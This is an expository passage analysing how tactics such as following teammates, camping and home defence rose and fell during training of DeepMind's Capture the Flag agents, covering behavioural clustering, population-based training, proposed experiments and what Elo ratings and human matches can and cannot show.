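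| 200,000 | Behavioural fingerprint most like that of human players |
| 450,000 | Rating nearly 1,600, with memory reads concentrated near the two bases |

### When the agents played most like people

Jaderberg and colleagues also computed a fingerprint for human players and compared it with those of agents from different points in training. Their measure was the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of frequencies p and q is

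H(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two players have no cluster in common. The full sum has one term for each of the 32 clusters, but three are enough to show how it works. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| | Following | Camping | Defence | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Agent midway | 36% | 16% | 48% | 0.10 |
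| Agent at the end | 4% | 16% | 80% | 0.26 |

For the agent midway through training, the square roots of the frequencies are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.693. For the humans, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0002. Half their sum is 0.0101, and the square root of that gives a distance of 0.10. For the agent at the end of training, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.035, so the distance is 0.26. Most of that distance comes from the decline in following.

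The square roots make the measure sensitive to rare behaviour. The difference between 1 and 5 per cent adds about 16 times as much to the sum as the difference between 41 and 45 per cent. A tactic that one player uses occasionally and the other hardly ever uses can therefore add a good deal to the distance.

The human fingerprint was closest to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 games, shortly after the agents had overtaken the strong human players. Over the remaining 250,000 games, the agents became stronger but divided their time less like people. Choosing an agent by its resemblance to human players would therefore have favored one from the middle of the run over the final agents, which had clearly higher ratings.

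Jaderberg and colleagues report which agent came closest but give no distances in their text, so the "most similar" agent could still have played rather differently from people. They could also choose only from the points in training that they analysed. The human sample was much smaller than the agents' 1,000 games each. Every participant played two games against Bot 3 and then seven in mixed teams with and against agents and other people. The researchers do not state which of these games supplied the human clips. If the clips came from the mixed games, the people faced different opponents than the agents did, which would explain some of the distance.

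### Which agents camped

No version of the agent without the temporal hierarchy camped, which is the clearest evidence of what a particular tactic required. Jaderberg and colleagues describe camping as a well-known tactic in human play.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate camping as a sequence of four steps, and a two-second clip captures only a small part of it. The "opponent base camping" cluster therefore counts moments that look like camping. To confirm that a player went to the base, waited, took the flag when it reappeared and left with it, someone has to check the order of the clips. The researchers do represent a game as a sequence of clusters, but the curves over training don't show the order.

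The finding also suggests that the rise and fall of tactics depends on more than how opponents adapt. An agent without the two-speed network and its external memory may never discover camping, whatever its opponents do.

### One run or many, one agent or thirty

Each agent had 1,000 recorded games, so luck in individual games can hardly explain a large change in frequency. The number of training runs is a more serious concern, because a second run with new random starting values might have produced the tactics in a different order, or different tactics. In the 2018 paper, Jaderberg and colleagues do not report how many independent runs they did or whether the tactics varied between runs.

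In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other and counted four tactics they had defined beforehand. They averaged the counts over 100 independent runs and compared them with those of agents acting at random. After 500 training episodes, the attackers moved in tandem in over 98 per cent of episodes and flanked in over 94 per cent. The environment takes much less compute than Capture the Flag, and the figures cover only the end of training, so they do not show how the tactics rose or fell. But they show that the tactics recur from run to run, which the Capture the Flag curves cannot show.

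It is also unclear whose behaviour the curves describe. The caption in the 2018 paper attributes them to "the FTW agent", while in DeepMind's post the caption to a version of the same graphs refers to "a population of FTW agents". The possible readings have different consequences:

- If the researchers followed one agent throughout, a tactic could disappear overnight because that agent copied another, while the rest of the population went on using it.
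- If they took the highest-rated agent at each point, the curve might jump between agents with different habits.
- If they averaged over all 30, a smooth decline could hide abrupt changes in individual agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues plot a mean and a standard deviation across the population for three hyperparameters elsewhere in the paper, but the caption for the tactics mentions neither. The supplement to the *Science* version, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, may give the number of runs and identify the tracked agent. Without those details, the safest reading is that the curves record what happened in at least one run.

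The training curves show only three of the 32 clusters, which the researchers chose to highlight. These three have clear names and dramatic curves, so they may give a poor idea of how the typical cluster behaved. Jaderberg and colleagues also show all 32 frequencies at several points in training and report that the whole fingerprint changed significantly, so the three tactics were not the only things that changed.

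### What the clusters can miss

A fingerprint describes players one at a time, so it can miss how teammates coordinate. Suppose one pair of agents defends together in half its games and attacks together in the other half, while in another pair one agent always defends and the other attacks. If defence and attack were the only clusters, each pair would spend 50 per cent of its time on each, and the fingerprints would be identical. The real clusters would reflect some of the difference, because the features record whether the teammate is in view or in the same room. But in its post, DeepMind attributes the decline in following to agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is a claim about pairs of players, and the frequency of one player's clips is weak evidence for it.

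*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google Research, 2022) presents a method that describes a group of agents and its individual members together. Like DeepMind's method, it uses a variational autoencoder, but it learns one code for the joint behaviour of all the agents and another for each agent that depends on the joint code. It needs only records of what the agents saw and did, not access to their networks or rewards.

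They tested it on a simple game in which three agents earn rewards by moving to any of three hills. In two of their 50 training runs, the agents ended with similar total rewards but had settled on different hills. The codes showed that one agent behaved the same way in both runs while the other two did not. The two runs would have looked alike on a graph of rewards.

In a second game, two agents choose between regions A and B, and both earn a reward of 1 if at least one of them is in A and both stay within the two regions. Three combinations therefore earn the same reward: both agents in A, or either one in A with the other in B. In one training run, the agents settled on one combination and kept it. In another, they switched back and forth between two combinations, and the separate codes showed that one agent was consistent while the other kept changing. Because the successful combinations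 earn the same reward, a pair can switch between them indefinitely without getting better or worse. A tactic in Capture the Flag could in principle also fade without any change in how well the agents play.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, a variational autoencoder that has only a joint code. The clusters were about equally tight, with an average distance within clusters of 0.18 for the simpler method and 0.17 for theirs in the hill game, and 0.16 for both in the other game. But the simpler method's codes reproduced each agent's actions less accurately, with an error of 6.9 compared with 1.3 in the hill game, and 5.0 compared with 2.4 in the other. Tight clusters can therefore leave out much of what individual agents are doing. The simpler method was not DeepMind's exact procedure, which encodes features of the game from one player's viewpoint, so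 the size of the gap does not carry over to the Capture the Flag results.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also checked their clusters against human judgement. OpenAI had released agents from four stages of training in a game of hide-and-seek, each labelled with its typical behaviour. Omidshafiei's team mixed 100 recordings from each stage and let their method sort them without the labels. The clusters corresponded well to OpenAI's descriptions. Jaderberg and colleagues report no similar check for the 32 clusters in Capture the Flag.

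DeepMind's researchers had to choose the number 32 themselves, because a Gaussian mixture needs the number of clusters in advance. With fewer clusters, following a flag carrier and following an empty-handed teammate might have merged into one, and with more, home defence might have split into several kinds, some rising while others fell. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a study of how to find faults in trained agents, uses a method that starts with every recording in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest pair. The higher the researcher sets the threshold for merging, the fewer behaviour patterns remain. For a simulated walking robot, hundreds of patterns remained even at the loosest of three thresholds. Repeating the Capture the Flag analysis with 16 and 64 clusters would show whether the three curves keep their shape.

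The length of the clips also matters. If a player switches from escorting a teammate to chasing an opponent halfway through a clip, the clip still counts towards only one cluster. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids fixed clips by assigning behaviour action by action, so the label can change as soon as the agent does something different. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) sorts an agent's movement into three states by its turning angle and step size over a window of seven steps. Short windows locate a change more precisely but make it harder to recognise a plan such as camping, which takes several seconds to play out. Two seconds is a reasonable compromise for Capture the Flag, though Jaderberg and colleagues do not compare it with other lengths.

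More recent work has begun to automate the naming of behaviours too. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents applied a method from the social sciences to six collections of agent recordings. The agents read the recordings repeatedly, proposed categories and revised them until new material added nothing. Their categories covered 73 to 91 per cent of the kinds of failure that human annotators had identified, as well as some that the annotators had missed.

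In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model summarises batches of games and then proposes 10 to 20 hypotheses about which behaviours grow stronger or weaker during training. This is close to what the Capture the Flag curves show, and nobody has to fix the number of categories beforehand. The hypotheses still need testing, because a language model may describe a trend that does not appear in the counts. DeepMind's agents also left records of positions, tags and flags rather than text, so someone would first have to convert those records into a form that a language model could summarise.

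## Why the tactics may have changed

The scripted opponents never changed, so the curves must reflect changes in the agents' own play, but they don't show why it changed. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline in following to better teamwork, and they connect the return of home defence with a change in the agents' internal rewards. Given how the agents trained, many may also have copied one successful agent along with its habits, or a tactic may have stopped working because other agents learned to counter it.

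Several of these could be true at once, and following and home defence need not have changed for the same reason.

### Better teamwork

In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues don't define cooperating "in a more complementary manner", but it most naturally means that the two players do different jobs, such as attacking and defending.

Two players who stay together can cover little more of the map than one player can, because the areas they can see and reach overlap. The two bases are usually at opposite ends of the map, and the agents tagged almost entirely at close range. In the games that Jaderberg and colleagues analysed, only 0.5 per cent of the agents' tags were from more than 5 map units away, compared with 17 per cent for humans. An agent that escorts its teammate across the map therefore cannot protect its own flag.

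An escort has its uses, though. Suppose one player has just picked up the opponents' flag. Its team scores if the carrier gets home and the team's own flag is there when it arrives. Let c₂ be the carrier's chance of getting home with an escort and c₁ its chance alone. Let h₁ be the chance that the team's own flag is at home if the teammate guards it, and h₀ the chance if nobody does. If the two events are independent, the chance of scoring is

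c₂h₀ if the players stay together, and c₁h₁ if they divide the work.

Dividing the work is better when a guard improves the flag's chances by a larger factor than an escort improves the carrier's (h₁/h₀ > c₂/c₁). The figures in this table are invented.

| | c₁ | c₂ | h₀ | h₁ | Together | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak carriers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Stronger carriers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
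| Weak carriers, better raiders | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

When flag carriers are weak, following them is slightly better than staying at the home base. Once carriers can protect themselves, an escort adds little and the teammate is more useful at the base. So the agents may simply have outgrown a tactic that was useful when they were mediocre players.

This differs somewhat from DeepMind's account. In the second row of the table, the players improve as individuals, and dividing the work becomes the better choice even though they coordinate no better than before. The trained agents were certainly skilled individually, hitting with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for the human players. But Jaderberg and colleagues don't report accuracy for agents from the middle of the run, so it isn't clear whether it rose as the agents followed their teammates less.

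The best evidence for teamwork is the fetch test without opponents, in which the full FTW agent averaged 37 flags, compared with 23 for the version without the temporal hierarchy and 9 for the self-play agent with Quake's default points. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the full agent had learned "a coordination strategy during maze navigation" that the simpler versions had not.

Under the rules of fetch, two players who coordinate could score twice as often as one player alone. Suppose it takes t seconds to get from one base to the other, and the flag reappears as soon as a player scores. A player alone needs 2t seconds per flag, for the way out and the way back. Two players who stay together also need 2t, because there is only one flag to carry. But if one player walks to the far base while the other carries the flag home, the first can pick up the next flag as soon as it appears, and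 the pair then scores every t seconds.

On these assumptions, sharing the work can at most double the number of flags. That could explain all of the difference between 23 and 37 flags (a factor of 1.6), but not the difference between 9 and 37 (a factor of about 4). So the full agents must also have travelled faster or got lost less often than the self-play agents. In this scheme the useful partner is the camper, which waits in the far base, while a follower contributes nothing.

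Jaderberg and colleagues also trained some agents on fetch alone, rewarding them only for picking up and capturing flags. The full network reached 44 flags, and the version without the temporal hierarchy reached 30. This 14-flag gap is the same as for the agents trained on Capture the Flag. The fetch-trained agents never met an opponent, so the two-speed network's advantage in this test doesn't depend on anything learned through competition.

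Fetch has a more basic weakness as evidence about the decline in following, because the published scores compare different kinds of agent and don't track one kind through training. If agents learned to share the work as they gave up following, an FTW agent with 200,000 games of training should score clearly below the final one, by more than its slower navigation would explain. The same problem affects a survey mentioned in DeepMind's post, in which people who had played alongside the agents rated them as more collaborative than human players. The post does not mention a similar survey about agents from earlier in training.

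The recordings against scripted players would allow a more direct test. If an agent spends 30 per cent of its time defending and 40 per cent attacking, and its teammate does the same without regard to it, then one will be defending while the other attacks for

2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of the game.

A perfectly coordinated pair could reach 60 per cent with the same individual frequencies. If DeepMind's account is right, the agents' figure should rise above the chance level as they follow their teammates less. If it stayed at the chance level, the agents would have changed their individual habits without learning to complement each other.

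### Changed internal rewards

A larger penalty for captures by the opponents could bring back home defence. Suppose that staying at home prevents two captures by the opponents per game but means the agent's team makes three fewer captures. If a capture by either side has a weight of 1, staying at home lowers the agent's internal reward by 1 point per game. If the penalty doubles to 2, the agent gains 4 points and loses 3, so reinforcement learning will push it towards defence.

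In this example, the agent's team does worse when the agent stays at home, because it gives up three captures to prevent two. PBT should therefore eliminate a penalty that is too large. But a larger penalty may correct a bias in the agent's learning. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, and the benefit of guarding a flag often comes later than the reward for picking one up. An agent that gives equal weight to captures by either side might therefore defend too little. If so, agents with a larger penalty would win more games, and PBT would spread that penalty through the population.

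That is a plausible account, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The penalty and the tactic rose in the same part of the run, which could happen in at least three other ways:

- As the agents became better at attacking, defence may have become more important for winning. Reinforcement learning would then have favoured defence while PBT separately favoured a larger penalty.
- An agent that already defended well may have had a large penalty by chance. Agents that copied it would have acquired both at once, because PBT copies the policy and the reward weights together.
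- The penalty may have risen for reasons unrelated to home defence. It also rewards an agent for chasing a flag carrier across the map, for example.

Biologists call the second of these hitchhiking, where a gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one. It is a real possibility in a population of only 30 agents.

A large penalty may not have been necessary for defence, because the agents had apparently defended their base earlier in the run, when the penalty was only half as large. But those early agents may have stayed in their base because they couldn't yet find their way out, and the clustering method might have counted some of that time as defence.

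The rewards offer even less of an explanation for the change in following. Being near a teammate is not one of the 13 rewarded events. An agent does get a reward when its teammate captures the flag, and if the weight on that reward declined, the agent would have less reason to escort its teammate. But the published curves cover only three kinds of event, and a teammate's capture is not among them.

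A comparison with agents whose rewards never changed would be much more informative. DeepMind trained two such versions, one by self-play and one with PBT. Both used Quake's default points, which include no penalty when the opponents score. If these agents had also returned to home defence late in training, a growing penalty could not have caused it. The researchers computed behaviour frequencies for the self-play version, but they did so at several points in training only for the full FTW agent, so this comparison cannot be made.

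### Copying within the population

PBT could change how often the agents used a tactic without any agent learning anything new. Suppose ten of the 30 agents follow a teammate 60 per cent of the time and the other twenty 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 40 per cent. If the ten frequent followers lose their comparisons and copy agents from the other group, the average drops to 30 per cent.

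It is possible to separate the two kinds of change exactly. Let zᵢ be how often agent i follows at the start of some period, and pᵢ its share of the population, which is 1/30. At the end, pᵢ′ is the share of agents descended from it and zᵢ′ is how often they follow on average. The change in the population's average is then

Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of copying and the second is the effect of learning within each line of descent. In the example, the first sum is −10 percentage points and the second is zero.

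To do this calculation, researchers need to know which agents copied which. The family tree in DeepMind's post shows that the company had these records. But the text of the post doesn't give the number of original agents that still had descendants at the end, and the published curves don't link the tactics to branches of the tree.

Earlier work on PBT gives an idea of what to expect. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for one population of image generators and one of Atari players. In both, every network left at the end of training descended from a single original. They explain that this is bound to happen eventually when each copy has only one parent, because the number of original lines can fall but never rise. Some other branches survived a long time before dying out, which the researchers took as a sign that PBT had explored several promising solutions.

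Capture the Flag agents copied in the same one-parent way, and a rough calculation shows that the run was probably long enough for one line to take over. Assume that each copy replaces a random agent with a copy of another random agent, so that success plays no part. Going backwards in time with k lines of descent left among N agents, a copying event joins two of them with probability k(k − 1)/N(N − 1). Adding up the average waiting times gives

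Σₖ N(N − 1)/k(k − 1) = (N − 1)², for k = 2 to N.

For 30 agents, this is 841 copies, or about 28 per agent. The 1,000-game wait after each change of settings allowed up to about 450 copies per agent. The actual number is unknown, but favouring winners makes a takeover faster. In the extreme case, one outstanding agent and its copies could double every 1,000 games and fill the population after five doublings, in about 1 per cent of the training run.

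Agents with a common ancestor could still behave differently, because each continued to learn after being copied. If the ancestor dates from 200,000 games before the end of training, its descendants had plenty of time to diverge. If it was more recent, the late curves would largely describe the behaviour of one group of closely related agents.

The 2018 paper lists PBT's greediness, its tendency to favour whatever is winning now, as a limitation. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) later measured the effect of this greediness on the learning rate for an image classifier. Lowering the learning rate usually gives an immediate improvement, but good schedules keep it high for much of the training. In populations of 50 networks, PBT lowered it too early. New networks trained with the schedules PBT had found reached an average accuracy of 71.7 per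 cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for a schedule designed by hand.

To remedy this, they divided the population into groups. One group selects for current performance, as in ordinary PBT, while the others select for how fast a network improves after switching to the next group's settings. The resulting schedules reached 76.5 per cent accuracy, and the method also beat ordinary PBT on two simulated robots.

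The learning rate is a setting, though, while a tactic is part of the policy. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two cases in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, using "hyperparameter collapse" for a population that gets stuck with short-sighted settings and "diversity collapse" for one whose members become too similar through repeated copying. They trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated bodies, with seven independent runs per task, and compared PBT with the same number of agents that had random settings and never copied one another.

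On four of the five tasks, PBT scored lower after a billion steps than the agents that never copied. On a walking task, PBT led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but by the end it had reached only 3,870, while the others had reached 7,005.

In another experiment, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all the agents the same fixed settings and let them copy only each other's policies. Copying improved the results on two of the tasks because it replaced unlucky agents with lucky ones. But it could also make the population do worse than agents that had trained separately, so copying policies can be harmful in itself. The researchers give the example of a task with a humanoid body, where a population can get stuck running on one leg because any change makes the agents perform worse at first.

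Less frequent copying helped on the humanoid task, where ordinary PBT compared agents every million steps but did best with comparisons every 50 million. In Capture the Flag, the minimum interval was 1,000 games, or 4.5 million steps. The tasks are too different to infer from this whether DeepMind's agents copied too often. Unlike the walking agents, which stalled, the Capture the Flag agents kept improving, at least by their ratings, but they might still have lost a tactic that would have been useful later.

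Copying leaves some things unexplained. It can spread only what at least one agent already does, so for home defence to return, some agent must have kept the habit or learned it again. Copying also doesn't explain why the successful agents followed teammates less than the others did. Either following less helped them win, in which case one of the other explanations is still needed, or it happened by chance to accompany something else that helped. If it was chance, a new run could easily turn out differently.

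McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give some idea of how a population develops without copying. They trained agents on a simplified, two-dimensional Capture the Flag, in populations of 1 to 16 whose members played together, and they describe no copying between them. To measure variety, they used the probability that two random agents choose different actions in the same state, which they calculate from

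½ Σₐ |π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s)|

averaged over pairs of agents and over states. Here π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and a runs over the possible actions in state s.

Variety increased with the size of the population, although nothing in the training rewarded it. Different starting values and separate experience were apparently enough to produce it. Larger populations were also stronger. The Elo rating was 751 for a single agent, 936 for two and 1,145 for 16, and most of the gain came from the first few additional agents. In two of the other three games that McKee and colleagues tried, variety made no significant difference to the rewards.

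If copying removed tactics from DeepMind's population, the same measure should fall when following teammates becomes less common. It would also show how much the 30 agents still varied at the end of training, which a tactic's average frequency cannot.

### Adaptation to the other agents

A tactic can also become less useful because the opponents improve. In the last row of the table on teamwork, carriers need an escort as much as ever, but the opponents have become better at raiding an unguarded base. The chance that an unguarded flag is at home falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so dividing the work becomes the better choice. Following declines just as it does when carriers get stronger, so the decline alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

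Opponents might also have learned to counter the escort directly. Two players who travel close together are easy to find, and a good tagger may be able to send both back to base. Teammates also changed during training. If most teammates have learned to stay at home, an agent that follows its teammate will end up at home too, and nobody will fetch the flag.

The agents' training partners changed, but Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how opponents responded to particular tactics. For example, they don't show that later agents found it easier than earlier ones to beat teams whose players followed their teammates.

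The test against Bot 3 shows that the agents' policy had changed, but it cannot show whether the cause was their opponents or changes in their own rewards or skill.

Late agents may still have been able to escort a teammate by following it, but they had little reason to in the test because their teammate was always competent. The FTW agent can remember earlier parts of a game, so it might follow a teammate that keeps losing the flag and leave a competent one alone. It might also follow much more often against opponents that hunt flag carriers more effectively than Bot 3.

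The return of home defence fits this explanation fairly well. If defence is worthwhile only against good attackers, agents may neglect it while attacks are weak and resume it when attacks improve. But a larger penalty for conceding captures would also bring defence back, and the available curves are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

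The changes in tactics are hard to explain, largely because rewards, policies and opponents all changed together. The clearest way to separate their effects would be to save the entire population around when following peaked, then continue training several copies under different conditions. The copies would share the same history, so later differences between them would be due to the new conditions or to chance.

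| Condition from the midpoint on | Result to expect | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights stay fixed | Home defence does not return | Changed internal rewards |
| Agents no longer copy one another | Following declines in some agents but persists in others | Copying |
| Opponents stop learning, while teammates continue | Following remains common | Adaptation to opponents |
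| Opponents stop learning, while teammates continue | Following declines and pairs divide the work more often | Better teamwork |

Training agents with the rewards fixed at their midpoint values would show whether home defence requires a growing penalty. A second experiment could use the final reward weights from the start of a new run, as the 2017 PBT study did with hyperparameters. If the penalty drives defence, agents in the second experiment should defend heavily much earlier. If they start to defend only when their opponents become dangerous, the penalty is probably not the main cause.

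Separating the effects of teamwork and individual skill would require one more experimental condition. DeepMind has already tested trained agents with some of their successful tags cancelled, to see how much they depended on accuracy. Agents from late in training could continue training with this handicap. If they began to escort each other again, that would suggest that agents follow teammates to make up for weak flag carriers. If they kept dividing the work, that would support the explanation that their coordination had improved.

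Every condition would need several runs. If following peaked midway and then faded in all of five runs, the pattern could still occur in as few as 55 per cent of runs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With ten out of ten, that lower limit rises to 74 per cent. Ten runs of each condition would be expensive at the scale of DeepMind's original run. A simplified game like the one McKee and colleagues used would cost much less, but researchers would first have to add evolving rewards and copying, and check that the same tactics appear.

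McKee and colleagues also had agents from separately trained populations play against each other. In Capture the Flag, two agents from one population played two from another. This would be a good test of whether a tactic disappeared for general reasons or because of one population's history. If following survived in some runs, agents from those runs could play against populations that had given it up, and a high win rate would suggest that the tactic had remained useful.

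Some of the most useful tests require only saved snapshots of the agents, with no further training. Researchers could pair the final agent with a teammate from the middle of the run, then match it against opponents from the middle of the run, then do both, and count how often it follows its teammate each time. If it starts to follow again when its teammate is weaker, it has kept the tactic and uses it when needed. If it rarely follows in any of these matches, it has either lost the habit or found something better to do, and researchers could tell which only from the match results.

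## Whether the agents lost strength as tactics faded

Most of DeepMind's published match results are for fully trained agents. They show how strong the agents were after following teammates had become rare, and how people could still beat them. Only the Elo ratings cover the period when the tactic faded.

### People against the trained agents

The 40 human players were split into five tournaments of eight. They played on new indoor maps. Their teammates and opponents were chosen at random and could be other people, FTW agents or agents without the temporal hierarchy. Nobody knew which players were human, and the rules did not allow people to communicate.

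In five-minute games, two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags than two FTW agents. Jaderberg and colleagues saw people beat a pair of agents only when each person had an agent as a teammate, and then in just 5 per cent of games.

The average comes from a fairly small sample. Forty people played seven games each, which fills 280 places, so at most 140 games could have matched two people against two FTW agents. The real number was probably much lower, because random matching also produced many other combinations. The margin is so large that the small sample hardly matters for deciding which side was stronger.

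The tournament's ban on communication may have weakened the human teams. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, points out in PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* that each agent responds individually to what it observes, while people can coordinate by talking or sending messages.

The agents also reacted much faster than people, attempting to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. An agent could become worse at tactics and still win more often if its aim and reactions improved enough.

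To test how much the agents relied on these skills, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of their tags in matches against Bot 3. When they reduced the agents' accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent, below the human level, the win rate fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Slowing successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds the agents still won 85 per cent of games. People took 627 milliseconds on average, so this test did not slow the agents to human speed. But the agents did not retrain with the handicap, and might have adapted if they had.

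In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues describe a further study with agents that trained with a built-in delay. These agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late, or four of their 15 steps per second. (PBS describes the delay as part of the 40-player tournament.)

| Human players | Games won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Professional games testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
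| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents made about as many tags as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. So their advantage must have come largely from what they did between tags, such as navigating and positioning themselves well.

It isn't entirely clear what the win rates measure. The post's chart of game events includes "delayed agent teammates", so at least some people seem to have played alongside a delayed agent. If two strong players faced two agents, a 21 per cent win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 115 points per player, ignoring draws. If each person had an agent as a teammate, the teams differed by only one player, and the gap would be about 230 points.

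The delayed agents were also trained separately. Their wins show that agents don't need superhuman reactions to beat people, but the post has no curves for their tactics, so it doesn't show whether following teammates also rose and fell during their training.

### Two testers look for weaknesses

In the tournament, people had only a few games to learn how the agents played. DeepMind also ran a study to test whether people could beat them with more time, practice and teamwork. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played as a team against two FTW agents. The agents' policy was fixed, so only the people could learn from one game to the next.

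The first test used a single, particularly complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, mapped those routes, and coordinated their captures to avoid them.

In the second test, the map changed every game, as it had in training. The testers found no strategy that won consistently. They won 25 per cent of games, drew 6.3 per cent and lost the rest, even after twelve hours of practice. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum gives twelve hours as the total, which may include the six hours on the fixed map.

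Readers could easily miss the defeat on the fixed map, because it appears in the supplement to the 2018 paper, while the main text mentions only the 25 per cent. IEEE Spectrum likewise notes that the *Science* article did not include the defeat, which was in a supplementary document that the press received.

The defeat shows that the agents had predictable habits that people could exploit, but not that giving up a tactic had made them vulnerable. An agent from the middle of the run, when following was common, may have had equally predictable routes. The testers could have checked this by using the same plan against a snapshot from that time. If it had worked just as well, the weakness would have existed before following declined.

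The fixed map put the agents at a disadvantage because in training, no opponent had time to learn an agent's usual routes. The agents' memory also covers only the current game, while the testers could build on what they had learned in dozens of games on the same map. Changing the maps removed the testers' advantage.

The second test is also mild evidence that the agents had not forgotten how to deal with common tactics such as camping. Such a weakness would probably have been present on every map. Experienced testers would presumably have tried the obvious tactics, and no tester won consistently.

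However, two people can try only a limited number of strategies in twelve hours, which is enough time for at most 144 five-minute games. Each FTW agent trained for about 450,000. An opponent trained for just as long solely to beat the fixed pair could try far more strategies, including ones that require faster reactions than people have.

An agent's exploitability is a measure of how badly it loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. If v(σ, π) is the average score of a team σ against a team with policy π, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, it can be written as

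exploitability(π) = max v(σ, π) − ½

where the maximum runs over all possible teams σ. It cannot be negative, because a team of identical agents would score ½ on average. Any real opponent that scores more than ½ therefore proves that there is a weakness, and its score gives a minimum for how serious the weakness is.

On the fixed map, the testers passed this mark. On the changing maps, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, for a score of 0.28 if a draw counts as half a win. This shows that the agents were hard for these two people to exploit in the time they had. It doesn't show how well the best possible opponent could do, because even a copy of the agents would have scored higher.

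Even the 25 per cent may be imprecise, since Jaderberg and colleagues do not give the number of games. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 16, with four wins and one draw. If the testers played only 16 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their win rate would be about 7 to 52 per cent.

### What the rising rating shows

PBT relied on Elo ratings that compared the current versions of the 30 agents only with one another. If the whole population had become worse at something, the ratings might not have shown it.

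The researchers based the published progress curve on separate evaluation matches. They put snapshots from different points in training into a pool with the simpler versions of the agent, Quake's scripted players and the human participants. They drew all the players in each match, both teammates and opponents, at random from this pool.

This is a much better test, because the scripted players and saved snapshots did not change. Between 180,000 games and the end of training, following mostly disappeared, but the agents' rating rose by about 300 points, so on average they became stronger against this pool. The rating would have fallen if giving up following had made them clearly worse against most opponents.

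The ratings also fit the tournament results fairly well. Wan reports ratings of 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong players and 1,050 for average ones. At those ratings, a strong player with an agent as a teammate should beat two agents about 15 per cent of the time, and an average player about 4 per cent. A fifth of the participants counted as strong, so the overall rate should be roughly 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent in the tournament. However, the tournament results helped to determine the human ratings, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

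### What an average can hide

Finding the ratings that make the results most likely has a useful mathematical consequence. At the best fit, every player i satisfies

Σ mᵢ(y − p) = 0

where the sum runs over all matches. Here y is the blue team's result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss), p is its predicted chance of winning, and mᵢ is the number of times player i appears in the blue team minus the number of times it appears in the red team. The ratings therefore predict each player's total score correctly. Nothing in the condition requires them to predict the results against any particular opponent.

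Three snapshots that beat one another in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, show how far the two can diverge. Suppose each pair plays 100 matches, with two copies of one snapshot against two copies of the other.

| Match | Actual result | Prediction from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Middle against early | Middle wins all 100 | 50 wins each |
| Late against middle | Late wins all 100 | 50 wins each |
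| Early against late | Early wins all 100 | 50 wins each |

Each snapshot wins 100 of its 200 matches, so the best fit gives all three the same rating. Equal ratings predict an even contest between every pair, and all of these predictions are wrong. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that nothing had changed between early and late training, even though the late agent could not beat the early one.

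If the agents had only gone in circles, their rating curve would have been flat, but the Capture the Flag ratings rose over the run. Agents can still go in circles while improving overall, as later tests of soccer agents showed. In this invented example, a snapshot of an agent from midway through training and one from late in training play each other and nine other opponents equally often.

| | Wins against the nine others | Wins against each other | Wins overall |
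|---|---|---|---|
| Midway snapshot | 70% | 80% | 71% |
| Late snapshot | 90% | 20% | 83% |

The late snapshot loses four out of five matches against the midway one, although its higher rating implies that it should win most of them. It is rated higher because it has more wins overall, and players with more wins get higher ratings when everyone plays everyone else equally often.

A snapshot's rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If many of them are weak, a snapshot can gain a good deal by beating them more reliably, and a new weakness against one strong opponent will have little effect on its rating. The same weakness will lower the rating much more if the pool contains many snapshots from the middle of the run. The scripted players, the self-play agents and most of the human participants were all much weaker than the final agents, so beating them is a useful minimum standard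 but not a very good test of whether a strong agent has forgotten something.

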